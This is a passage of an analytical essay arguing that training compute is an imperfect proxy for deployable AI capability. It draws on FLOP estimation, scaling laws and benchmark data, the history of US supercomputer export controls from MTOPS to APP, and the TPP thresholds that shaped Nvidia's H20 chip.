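# When training compute is a misleading proxy for deployable AI capability

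## What compute counts measure

"Compute" means the arithmetic that chips perform to build or run an AI model. Analysts count it because they can often work it out from public facts, and because models built with more compute have generally been better. Governments write these counts into export rules and AI laws, and forecasters extrapolate them. Both use the count as a proxy for what people can do with the resulting AI, but how good a proxy it is varies a great deal from case to case.

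A model trained with less compute can score higher on a test than one trained with more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the June 2023 version of GPT-4. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released a year later, took about 1.3 × 10^24, a sixteenth as many. When Epoch gave both models GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4 answered 33% correctly and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered 43%. The GPT-4 compute figure is rough, but even the bottom of Epoch's 90% range (8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25) is about six times the DeepSeek figure.

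### Amounts and speeds

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses NVIDIA's A100 chip as an example. The chip's top speed is 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, it would need nearly 3,900 years to perform the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the large language model that Meta released in July 2024.

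Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model's weights, the learned numbers (also called parameters) that make up the model. Installed compute is the stock of chips that an organisation or a country has in place. People report it as the number of chips, their power draw, or their combined peak performance, which is the speed the chips would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Peak performance depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so an analyst can double the reported figure for a country's installed compute by switching formats.

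Installed compute counts as training compute only for the time the chips spend on a training run. The chips could also be serving a finished model to users or waiting for another job. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 held about 24,000 H100s, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that the main training stage of the 405B model used at most about 16,000 of them.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

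Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from either the model or the hardware.

To start from the model, one needs its size and the amount of text it learned from. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward reading, so 4 operations more. Hence

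C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is also the figure that Meta itself gives.

The hardware route multiplies four quantities:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

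Utilisation, for AI models usually "model FLOP utilisation" or MFU, is the useful operations per second divided by peak performance. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting, for data from memory, for other chips, or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. The Llama Team measured 38–43%. In one main configuration, 16,384 H100s each sustained about 400 teraFLOP/s, which the team reports as 41% of peak. For the time, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for about 78 days, or 6.78 × 10^6 seconds:

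16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 × (6.78 × 10^6) ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate of 4.5 × 10^25 is nearly a fifth higher than the other estimate of 3.8 × 10^25. Part of the gap arises because the factor of 6 leaves out the operations a model uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a fuller count of 4.06 × 10^25. The rest of the gap is probably from time when Meta had the chips reserved but they were not training at full speed. The Llama Team's log of interruptions includes 148 faulty chips and 72 failures of chip memory. The two estimates are still close, given that training compute differs between models by factors of ten and a hundred.

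Erben and colleagues compared the two methods of estimating training compute on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The uncertainty is much larger where developers disclose little. Epoch attaches a margin of threefold either way to its most confident figures, tenfold to those it rates "likely" and about thirtyfold to speculative ones. It infers some figures from a model's test scores, and warns that these must be left out of any study of how scores depend on compute because they already assume such a relationship.

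Compute estimates for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, normally count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but activates 21 billion per token, and Epoch's estimate uses the 21 billion. Using all 236 billion in the formula would wrongly give 1.4 × 10^25, eleven times as much, and remove much of the contrast with GPT-4. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also counts active parameters.

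Compute counts also depend on which training stages they include. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used to account for nearly all of the compute. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Erben and colleagues estimate that one major part of Llama 3.1 405B's post-training used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that works through problems step by step, they cite a post-training share of about 20%. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the rest was so small. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final weights.

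Neither rule settles how to count compute for a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch notes that Flash therefore implicitly includes Pro's training compute. Adding that compute can change the figure for Flash far more than switching between the two formulas.

### From installed chips to a result

Deployable capability is what a given user can do with AI, where and when they need it, with the hardware, software, data and staff they have. After chips are delivered, many things have to go right before a user can get such results.

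Engineers first have to make the chips work together as a cluster and keep them working. At a scale of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every thirty minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. The developer then has to use the cluster for a training run, with data and a design that may be well or badly chosen. The run produces a set of weights, which can be used only on hardware that can hold them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs eleven of them just to hold the weights in that form, and Meta's servers have eight each. An organisation that downloads the weights and owns one of these servers cannot run the model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, without first compressing it.

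Once the model runs, both latency and throughput matter. Latency is the time until one answer arrives, and throughput is the total work the system finishes per second. If a server takes in a hundred questions together and returns all the answers after twenty seconds, its throughput is five answers per second and its latency is twenty seconds. That suits a company summarising old contracts overnight, but not someone who needs an answer within two seconds. Both quantities depend on the model's size and internal dimensions, the length of the input and how the operator divides the model among chips, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) describes for Llama 3.1.

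Most serious uses also involve a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The output then goes to a user with a task and a deadline, who may not know how to use the answer.

A compute count taken at one step does not establish the outcome of later steps. An analyst can know how many chips a company has installed without knowing whether it has trained a good model on them, or know a model's training compute without knowing whether a particular clinic can get an answer from it before the patient leaves.

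### Scaling laws

If so much can intervene, why count compute at all? The main reason is a set of regularities known as scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power law in training compute. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line,

log(error) = a + b × log(C)

with b negative, so that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the contributions of model size and data. In their form the loss L is

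L = F + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

where F is a floor that no amount of scaling removes and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer can spend the same amount on a large model with little data or on a smaller one with more, and the formula gives a different loss for each.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with almost the same compute, but Chinchilla was clearly the better model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, four times the data and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP. So even the early scaling laws predicted good results only when developers divided compute well between model size and training data.

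Developers rely on these laws when they plan. Before training its flagship, the Llama Team trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated. The fit recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25, close to what Meta then built. The team also forecast the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, in two steps: from compute to the model's confidence in the right answers, and from that confidence to accuracy. The forecast reached across about four orders of magnitude of compute and came out only slightly too low. (For the second step the team also drew on its older Llama 2 models.)

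The finished model family shows the same pattern. The compute figures in the table below come from the formula above and assume 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller models. The scores are percentages that Meta reported on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning), GPQA and MATH (competition mathematics).

| Llama 3.1 model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
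| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 48.3 | 32.8 | 51.9 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 66.4 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 |

Each step up in compute raises the score on every test, but the second step, a sixfold increase, raises scores much less than the first, which is nearly ninefold. The comparison is also slightly confounded because Meta used the 405B model to improve the two smaller models during post-training. Without that help, they would presumably have trailed by more.

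### How closely scores follow compute

The relation between compute and capability is looser across models from different developers. In Epoch AI's data on GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing, and above that level accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, GPT-4 would have scored nearly 15 points higher than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but it scored 10 points lower. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, a later version of the same analysis, Denain (2025) observes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 outperform older ones of equal compute. He also notes that many of the best models are missing from the trend because nobody outside the companies that built them has a usable estimate of their compute.

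Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the most thorough measurement of the scatter in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected MMLU-Pro scores and compute figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a regression to separate the effect of compute from those of release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample and 45% among major developers.

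After the regression controls for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still turn compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Based on the regression's slope, that gap is roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65% with the same compute.

The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, gives compute a larger role because it describes how the best models came to be so much better than their predecessors. It gives little help to someone comparing two rivals of the same year. The three economists split the scores of the top models from their first and last periods into components. Compute made up 77% of the score for Llama 2 70B, the first of these, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the last. The compute of these leading models had grown by a factor of nearly 5,000, far more than any difference in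 technique.

Mertens and colleagues' analysis uses an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which may well be too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

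Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute correlates strongly with loss, only weakly with performance aggregated over many tasks, and not reliably with performance on any single task. The Llama Team's experiments suggest why single-task performance is hard to predict from compute. A brief final phase of training on school mathematics problems, using very little compute, raised the 8B model's score on new problems of that kind by 24% but barely changed the 405B model's score.

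Epoch AI's broadest measure, its Capabilities Index, avoids the weakness of single tests by combining dozens of them into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which makes no assumption about how capability grows with compute, so any relation between the two comes from the data. Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute and release date. Newer models have had both more compute and better methods, so a simple correlation between compute and capability also reflects the better methods.

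The relation between training compute and capability is also best documented for models up to early 2025, and is much less certain for the systems that matter most now. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because the study's data do not capture the computation used while answering. When they added ten of these models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Contributors to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that compute figures are scarcest for closed models, especially recent ones.

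### Two claims about compute

People who cite scaling laws in support of compute counts often conflate two claims. The first is that more compute produces a better model when the developer keeps the method fixed. The second is that when two models are made by different methods, the one trained with more compute is more capable.

The loss curves, Meta's forecast and the Llama family's scores strongly support the claim about a fixed method. That claim mainly helps developers decide how large a run to pay for. Regulators and intelligence analysts usually compare models whose makers used different data, designs and post-training, so they need the claim about different methods, which has only statistical support. That claim is more reliable when the gap in compute is larger. A thousandfold lead is hard to make up by technique, but a threefold lead is well inside the spread that Mertens and colleagues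 found between models from a single developer, and so is GPT-4's sixteenfold lead over DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Equal compute counts from 2023 and 2025 therefore do not indicate equal capability.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, a use that doesn't require it to be an accurate proxy. They accept that capability tests would be a better guide to risk, but an official can estimate compute before a training run begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Their argument seems right for this limited use.

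Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily avoid such a filter, since for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model. But a developer with a better algorithm can use less compute without ending up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually and that officials can adjust the filter as this happens. Because algorithms improve several-fold a year, officials would have to adjust it often.

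## Clustered computers and US export controls, 1991 to 2006

American officials had already applied a filter of this kind to computer exports in the 1990s, and they had to adjust it often. They wanted to keep fast machines away from weapons programmes in countries such as China, Russia and Iraq, and they needed a rule that manufacturers could follow before shipping. From 1991 the Commerce Department used MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a peak speed that a company can calculate from a computer's design without running a program on it. American controls on AI chips have since used a peak speed too.

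*Export Controls* (2000), a report to the Senate from the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes how the rule worked. From January 1996 the rule sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell computers of any speed to tier 1, chiefly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries that worried the US government more, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government banned nearly all sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. In August 2000 the Clinton administration replaced the two tier 3 limits with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

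### A limit that followed the market

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) of the Congressional Research Service, traces how far the limit moved. The first two figures below applied to exports generally, and the later ones to civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
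| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because officials based it on the computers manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the administration set the limit slightly higher. The 2002 limit reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries.

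In the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress also required the President to report all militarily significant uses of computers at each new limit and to assess what those uses meant for national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses. In a 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. Of these, 47 ran on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 decision freed from licensing.

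The three researchers did not treat these ratings as minimum requirements, because a program that had run on a machine with a certain rating might fail on one with a higher rating or run on one with a lower rating. They also wanted to establish which countries could use fast computers productively, and for which purposes. They asked the American national security agencies but got few answers, and the government was limiting the speed of foreign computers without knowing much about what their owners could do with them.

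Nuclear weapons were the most serious concern, but a computer's speed was only a rough guide to how much it would help a state develop them. In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, which had investigated technology transfers to China, reported that computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help in designing warheads but were not necessary. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. A state that wants to simulate explosions also needs data and software from real tests, which few states have. The same computer could therefore be much more useful to China, which had tested weapons, than to a country that had not. Ratings were no better a guide for conventional weapons. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

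### Fast computers from slow ones

The limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could order many slower computers and join them into a cluster. The owner connects the machines over a network, gives each one a share of the calculation, and installs software that passes intermediate results between them. In February 2000 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, analysed how hard this was and found that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers, that the software was widely available, and that universities around the world taught the programming methods.

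In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, built a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 ordinary processors, for about $150,000. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, or about 540 per processor. An exporter could have sold such processors to China individually under the 1996 rules, but the cluster's rating exceeded even the August 2000 limit.

A Commerce Department technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Livermore later confirmed the figure. That was two and a half times the limit the administration set for tier 3 countries the following year. India, a tier 3 country, also had clusters. GAO published a photograph of one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as at risk of diverting goods to weapons work, was advertising its own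 new cluster design.

GAO concluded that the export controls were ineffective because they could not stop countries of concern from assembling clustered computers. The President's reports to Congress discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. Livermore warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

### Adding up the ratings

Total MTOPS overstated what a cluster could do. Multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers leaves out the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results. Even for a single machine, MTOPS was incomplete, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and did not measure how quickly the processor could fetch numbers from memory or move them around inside the computer.

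Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio holds between machines with the same rating, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS did the work of a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000. After August 2000 a buyer in tier 3 could have bought that purpose-built machine without a licence. In 1995 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, brought together specialists who made a similar estimate. They thought that after six months to a year of programming, a cluster totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS could roughly match a single computer of 20,000 on a given problem. The institute kept little documentation to support this estimate.

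The limit of 28,000 MTOPS did not account for clusters that a buyer could assemble, and the total of 70,000 MTOPS overstated what the assembled cluster could do.

Clusters were also harder to operate than to build, as officials at Los Alamos told GAO. A computing centre has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data among computers, local disks, networks and long-term storage. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software that did most of this automatically, but people who assembled their own clusters had to do it by hand.

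Livermore doubted that this burden would hold back the countries the controls targeted. American laboratories paid vendors for support, but India and China had plenty of skilled workers at low wages. Later events support Livermore's view that the operating problems were manageable. Clusters of ordinary processors came to dominate supercomputing, and companies now train AI models on them too. However, while technicians can schedule jobs and copy files, hiring more of them will not cut a calculation's running time from two hours to two minutes.

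### Useful speed and peak speed

GAO's report relies mostly on officials' judgements for its evidence of what clusters could do. In *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, Games (2001) surveyed people who used fast computers for defence and intelligence work. Richard Games worked at MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government. The Pentagon commissioned the survey because Cray, the American supercomputer maker, had asked the government to lift an import duty on Japanese vector supercomputers.

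A vector supercomputer has a few custom-made processors that each apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and memory fast enough to keep them supplied. The alternative, which Games calls a commodity machine, uses the same kind of mass-produced processors as desktop computers and servers. Commodity machines included clusters and large computers that manufacturers such as SGI and IBM designed and sold as complete systems. Most of the survey's measurements come from those complete systems. They show what happened when users moved from vector to ordinary processors, and home-made clusters would probably have done no better.

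The interviews took two weeks in April 2001 and covered ten areas of work, from weather forecasting to missile defence. At most 54 people took part, and Games describes the survey as a small, non-scientific sample. It left out the Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, whose work was the main reason for worrying about computer exports.

Utilisation had often been around 50% on the older vector machines. When users moved the same programs to commodity machines, it often fell to 10% or less. The drop varied with the program:

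| Application | Vector machine | Commodity machine |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather model | 40–45% | 10–15% |
| Fluid dynamics with a changing grid | 50% | 2–10% |
| Radar images from the U2 spy plane | 50% | 16%, later 29% |
| Radar signatures of stealth aircraft | 70–80% | 70–90% |

Much of the loss came from memory, because an ordinary processor could do arithmetic much faster than its main memory could deliver the numbers. It made up for this with a cache, a small, fast store for numbers the program would soon need again. The stealth calculation solves a large, regular set of equations and reuses each number many times, so the cache worked well. Radar imaging was regular enough to benefit too, and its utilisation rose from 16% to 29% as SGI introduced new processors with faster caches. A fluid dynamics program that keeps rearranging its grid reads from scattered places in memory, so the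 processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, was the only one of the ten areas in which Games found that commodity machines were not capable enough. It was the worst case because it required fast access to unpredictable places in a very large memory.

To show what the difference in utilisation meant, Games compares two hypothetical computers. One has 16 vector processors with a peak of 10 gigaFLOP/s each (10 billion operations per second), and the other has 800 commodity processors with a peak of 1 gigaFLOP/s each:

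16 × 10 × 50% = 80 gigaFLOP/s

800 × 1 × 10% = 80 gigaFLOP/s

The two machines do the same useful work per second, although the commodity machine's peak is five times as high. This comparison is an illustration that uses typical figures. In the survey, commodity machines delivered 2% of their peak on one program and 90% on another, so an official could not have corrected the peak figure with any single discount.

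Moving to commodity machines also took up researchers' time. A programmer could often adapt a program to a vector supercomputer by adding a few instructions for the compiler, the software that translates the program for the machine. On most large commodity machines, each processor had its own memory, so the programmer had to write out every exchange of data between processors. Weather researchers needed about three years to convert their programs. Games cites an assessment that European forecasters, who could buy Japanese vector machines, were five years ahead of American ones, and that their three-day typhoon forecasts were as accurate as American two-day forecasts. The vector machines were one of the reasons for the gap, because they had left the Europeans more time for meteorology.

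### Bigger problems and faster answers

Users who added processors to a commodity machine often reported excellent results, but many were measuring their ability to solve larger problems. To measure fixed-problem speedup, a user keeps the problem the same, adds processors and sees how much sooner the answer arrives. If t(1) is the time on one processor and t(n) the time on n processors, then

speedup = t(1) / t(n)

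and dividing the speedup by n gives the parallel efficiency. An efficiency of 100% means that twice as many processors take half the time. To measure scaled-problem speedup, the user enlarges the problem along with the machine, for instance by giving a weather model a finer grid, and checks whether the time stays about the same.

A simple example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a forecast takes one processor 100 minutes, and that any group of processors also needs one minute to exchange data, however many there are. Then

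t(n) = 100/n + 1

The forecast takes 11 minutes with 10 processors, 2 minutes with 100, and 1.1 minutes with 1,000. The last tenfold increase saves only 54 seconds. But a forecast with ten times as much arithmetic would take 1,000/1,000 + 1 = 2 minutes on 1,000 processors, the same time as the original forecast on 100. The additional processors are therefore much more useful for adding detail than for finishing the original forecast sooner.

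Users in the survey reported that one program for simulating the effects of bombs on buildings scaled almost perfectly to 512 processors in 90% of its uses, provided the problem grew with the number of processors. It scaled less well when the simulation contained many small flying fragments, which forced all the processors to communicate. A wave-forecasting program stopped gaining speed at around 24 to 32 processors.

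Games observes that scaled-problem speedup suits research, where more detail is nearly always welcome, and that fixed-problem speedup matters more in operations, where the answer is needed by a deadline. Neither measures utilisation. If each processor works at 10% of its peak and the parallel efficiency is 80%, the machine delivers 8% of its peak. Most users in the survey could readily state their parallel efficiency, usually for scaled problems, but many did not know their utilisation.

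### Answers on a deadline

Members of the Commerce Department's advisory committee and a Pentagon official told GAO that clusters might not be practical for programs that programmers could not split into parallel parts, or for programs for battlefield operations that rely on rapid solutions. The second doubt, about speed, bears most directly on military power. This was a cautious opinion, given without test results. The President's August 2000 report likewise mentioned a small number of applications that still required traditional computers, but did not name them.

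Games gives the example of a weather model that scientists at the contractor SAIC ran to predict how wind would spread hazardous gases and particles. Military planners needed its results within ten hours, and a commodity machine with 16 processors met that limit. People downwind of a real terrorist gas attack would have needed a forecast much sooner, and a larger commodity machine might not have provided one. The model readjusted its grid 10 to 15 times in each ten-hour run, and that work was sequential, so extra processors could not speed it up. Communication between processors limited how much they could speed up the rest.

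Nobody had tried the model in a crisis, so the judgement that it could not serve in one was inferred from how it scaled. That judgement also applied only at the level of detail the scientists were using. A coarser forecast would have been quicker, and perhaps good enough to decide which streets to evacuate. The difficulty was not limited to commodity machines, because the group also ran the model on a Cray vector computer within the same ten-hour cycle. The scientists hoped that a newer Japanese vector machine would be fast enough.

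Commodity machines handled other time-critical work well. The U2 program turned radar signals into images for intelligence staff, and the military installed it at ground stations in the field. Games also knew of missile defence projects that processed radar signals on commodity machines, and found a naval test centre that used them for real-time simulations with human participants. The processors in these machines shared memory, and the test centre added special networking hardware to keep its timing predictable, so these examples do not show that a cluster of office computers could have done the same work.

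Commanding forces in battle does not always require a fast computer either. Drawing on a 2001 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McLoughlin and Fergusson note that clusters could handle some battlefield management calculations and that ordinary laptops could run battlefield management software in the field.

The original warning about clusters and rapid solutions was too broad. How quickly a cluster could finish a given calculation depended on whether programmers could divide it among processors that seldom had to wait for one another, which MTOPS figures did not reflect.

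### Adjusted Peak Performance

MTOPS still had defenders, who argued, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, that it put every type of computer on one scale, that officials could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. Experts from government, industry and universities who met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by up to a factor of two, but judged MTOPS still good enough for controlling single machines. By 2000, the experts GAO consulted no longer trusted it even for that, because the speed of new processors increasingly depended on how quickly they moved data internally.

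Finding a replacement was harder. The Commerce Department's advisers considered counting processors, but computer specialists did not agree on what a processor was. They also considered Linpack, a standard test of how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations. Unlike a processor count, Linpack would have measured real work. The stealth calculations in the MITRE survey solve the same kind of equations, but they were the ones that ran about as well on commodity machines as on vector machines. Linpack scores would therefore have made commodity machines look too good for most of the other work in the survey.

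Pentagon officials were discussing a limit based on how fast data could move between processor and memory, which was more closely related to the cause of low utilisation. Others proposed controlling the network equipment that turns separate computers into a cluster, but manufacturers around the world already sold it cheaply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded that no single measure would be adequate and recommended dropping the controls.

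The governments involved chose a new formula instead. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, approved a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Commerce Department adopted it in April 2006. In simplified form,

APP = sum over all processors of (R × F × W)

R is the largest number of 64-bit floating-point operations that a processor can complete in one clock cycle, F is its clock frequency, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraFLOP/s (WT). An ordinary processor that completes one such operation per cycle at 800 megahertz has an APP of

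1 × (8 × 10^8) × 0.3 = 2.4 × 10^8 operations per second, or 0.00024 WT

The weights are in effect rough estimates of utilisation. They treat a vector processor as three times as effective as an ordinary one with the same peak speed, while the MITRE survey's typical utilisation figures, 50% for vector processors and 10% for commodity ones, suggest a factor of five. APP would rate the survey's hypothetical computer with 16 vector processors at 0.144 WT and the one with 800 commodity processors at 0.24 WT. The two would do equal amounts of useful work, so APP compares them much better than peak speed does, putting the commodity computer ahead by a factor of 1.7 instead of five.

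APP did not prevent clustering, because a buyer could still order machines below the limit and connect them. Its fixed weights also suited some programs far better than others. If a commodity machine and a vector machine had the same APP rating, the commodity machine would have done about five times as much useful work on the stealth calculation, where both kinds of processor reached similar utilisation. On the fluid dynamics program at its worst, where the commodity machine reached 2% utilisation and the vector machine 50%, it would have done a fifth as much as the vector machine.

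## The H20 chip and the limits of counting operations

American officials returned to limiting peak speed in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on AI chips. Like MTOPS in the 1990s, the new measure is a theoretical maximum. In its revised rule a year later, BIS (2023) said it imposed the controls because China wanted advanced chips to develop and deploy AI models that could improve its weapons and surveillance.

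Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, responded by designing chips for China that stayed within the limits. The H20, produced after the 2023 revision, has about 15% of the H100's peak speed, but it should be faster than the H100 for some common uses of a trained language model.

### How BIS rates a chip

The measure is total processing performance (TPP). The control's official text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as

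TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second at its theoretical peak. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the advertised speed in teraFLOP/s. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it stops the rating from doubling when someone switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, as the H100's peak speed does:

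989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A chip's TPP is the highest result from any of its number formats. Nvidia advertises 3,958 teraFLOP/s for the H100 at 8 bits, but that figure isn't used for TPP because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached a rating of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips without reducing their arithmetic speed. BIS decided that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 BIS therefore replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Only area made with modern, non-planar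 transistors counts.

For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 thresholds work like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | expedited |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | expedited |

CSET's analysts think officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 because Chinese companies could train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. On its own, that threshold would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, but density separates newer, more efficient designs from older ones. BIS adds up the ratings of chips on the same circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by putting several weak chips on one board. A customer can still connect many boards, as buyers in the 1990s did with computers.

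### What Nvidia kept in the H20

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* reports that the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. To avoid the last row of the table, it also needs a density below 3.2, which requires a logic area of more than 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres.

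The table below compares the H20 with the H100 and with the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia, except the H200's speed without sparsity, which comes from Lenovo Press.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits (teraFLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
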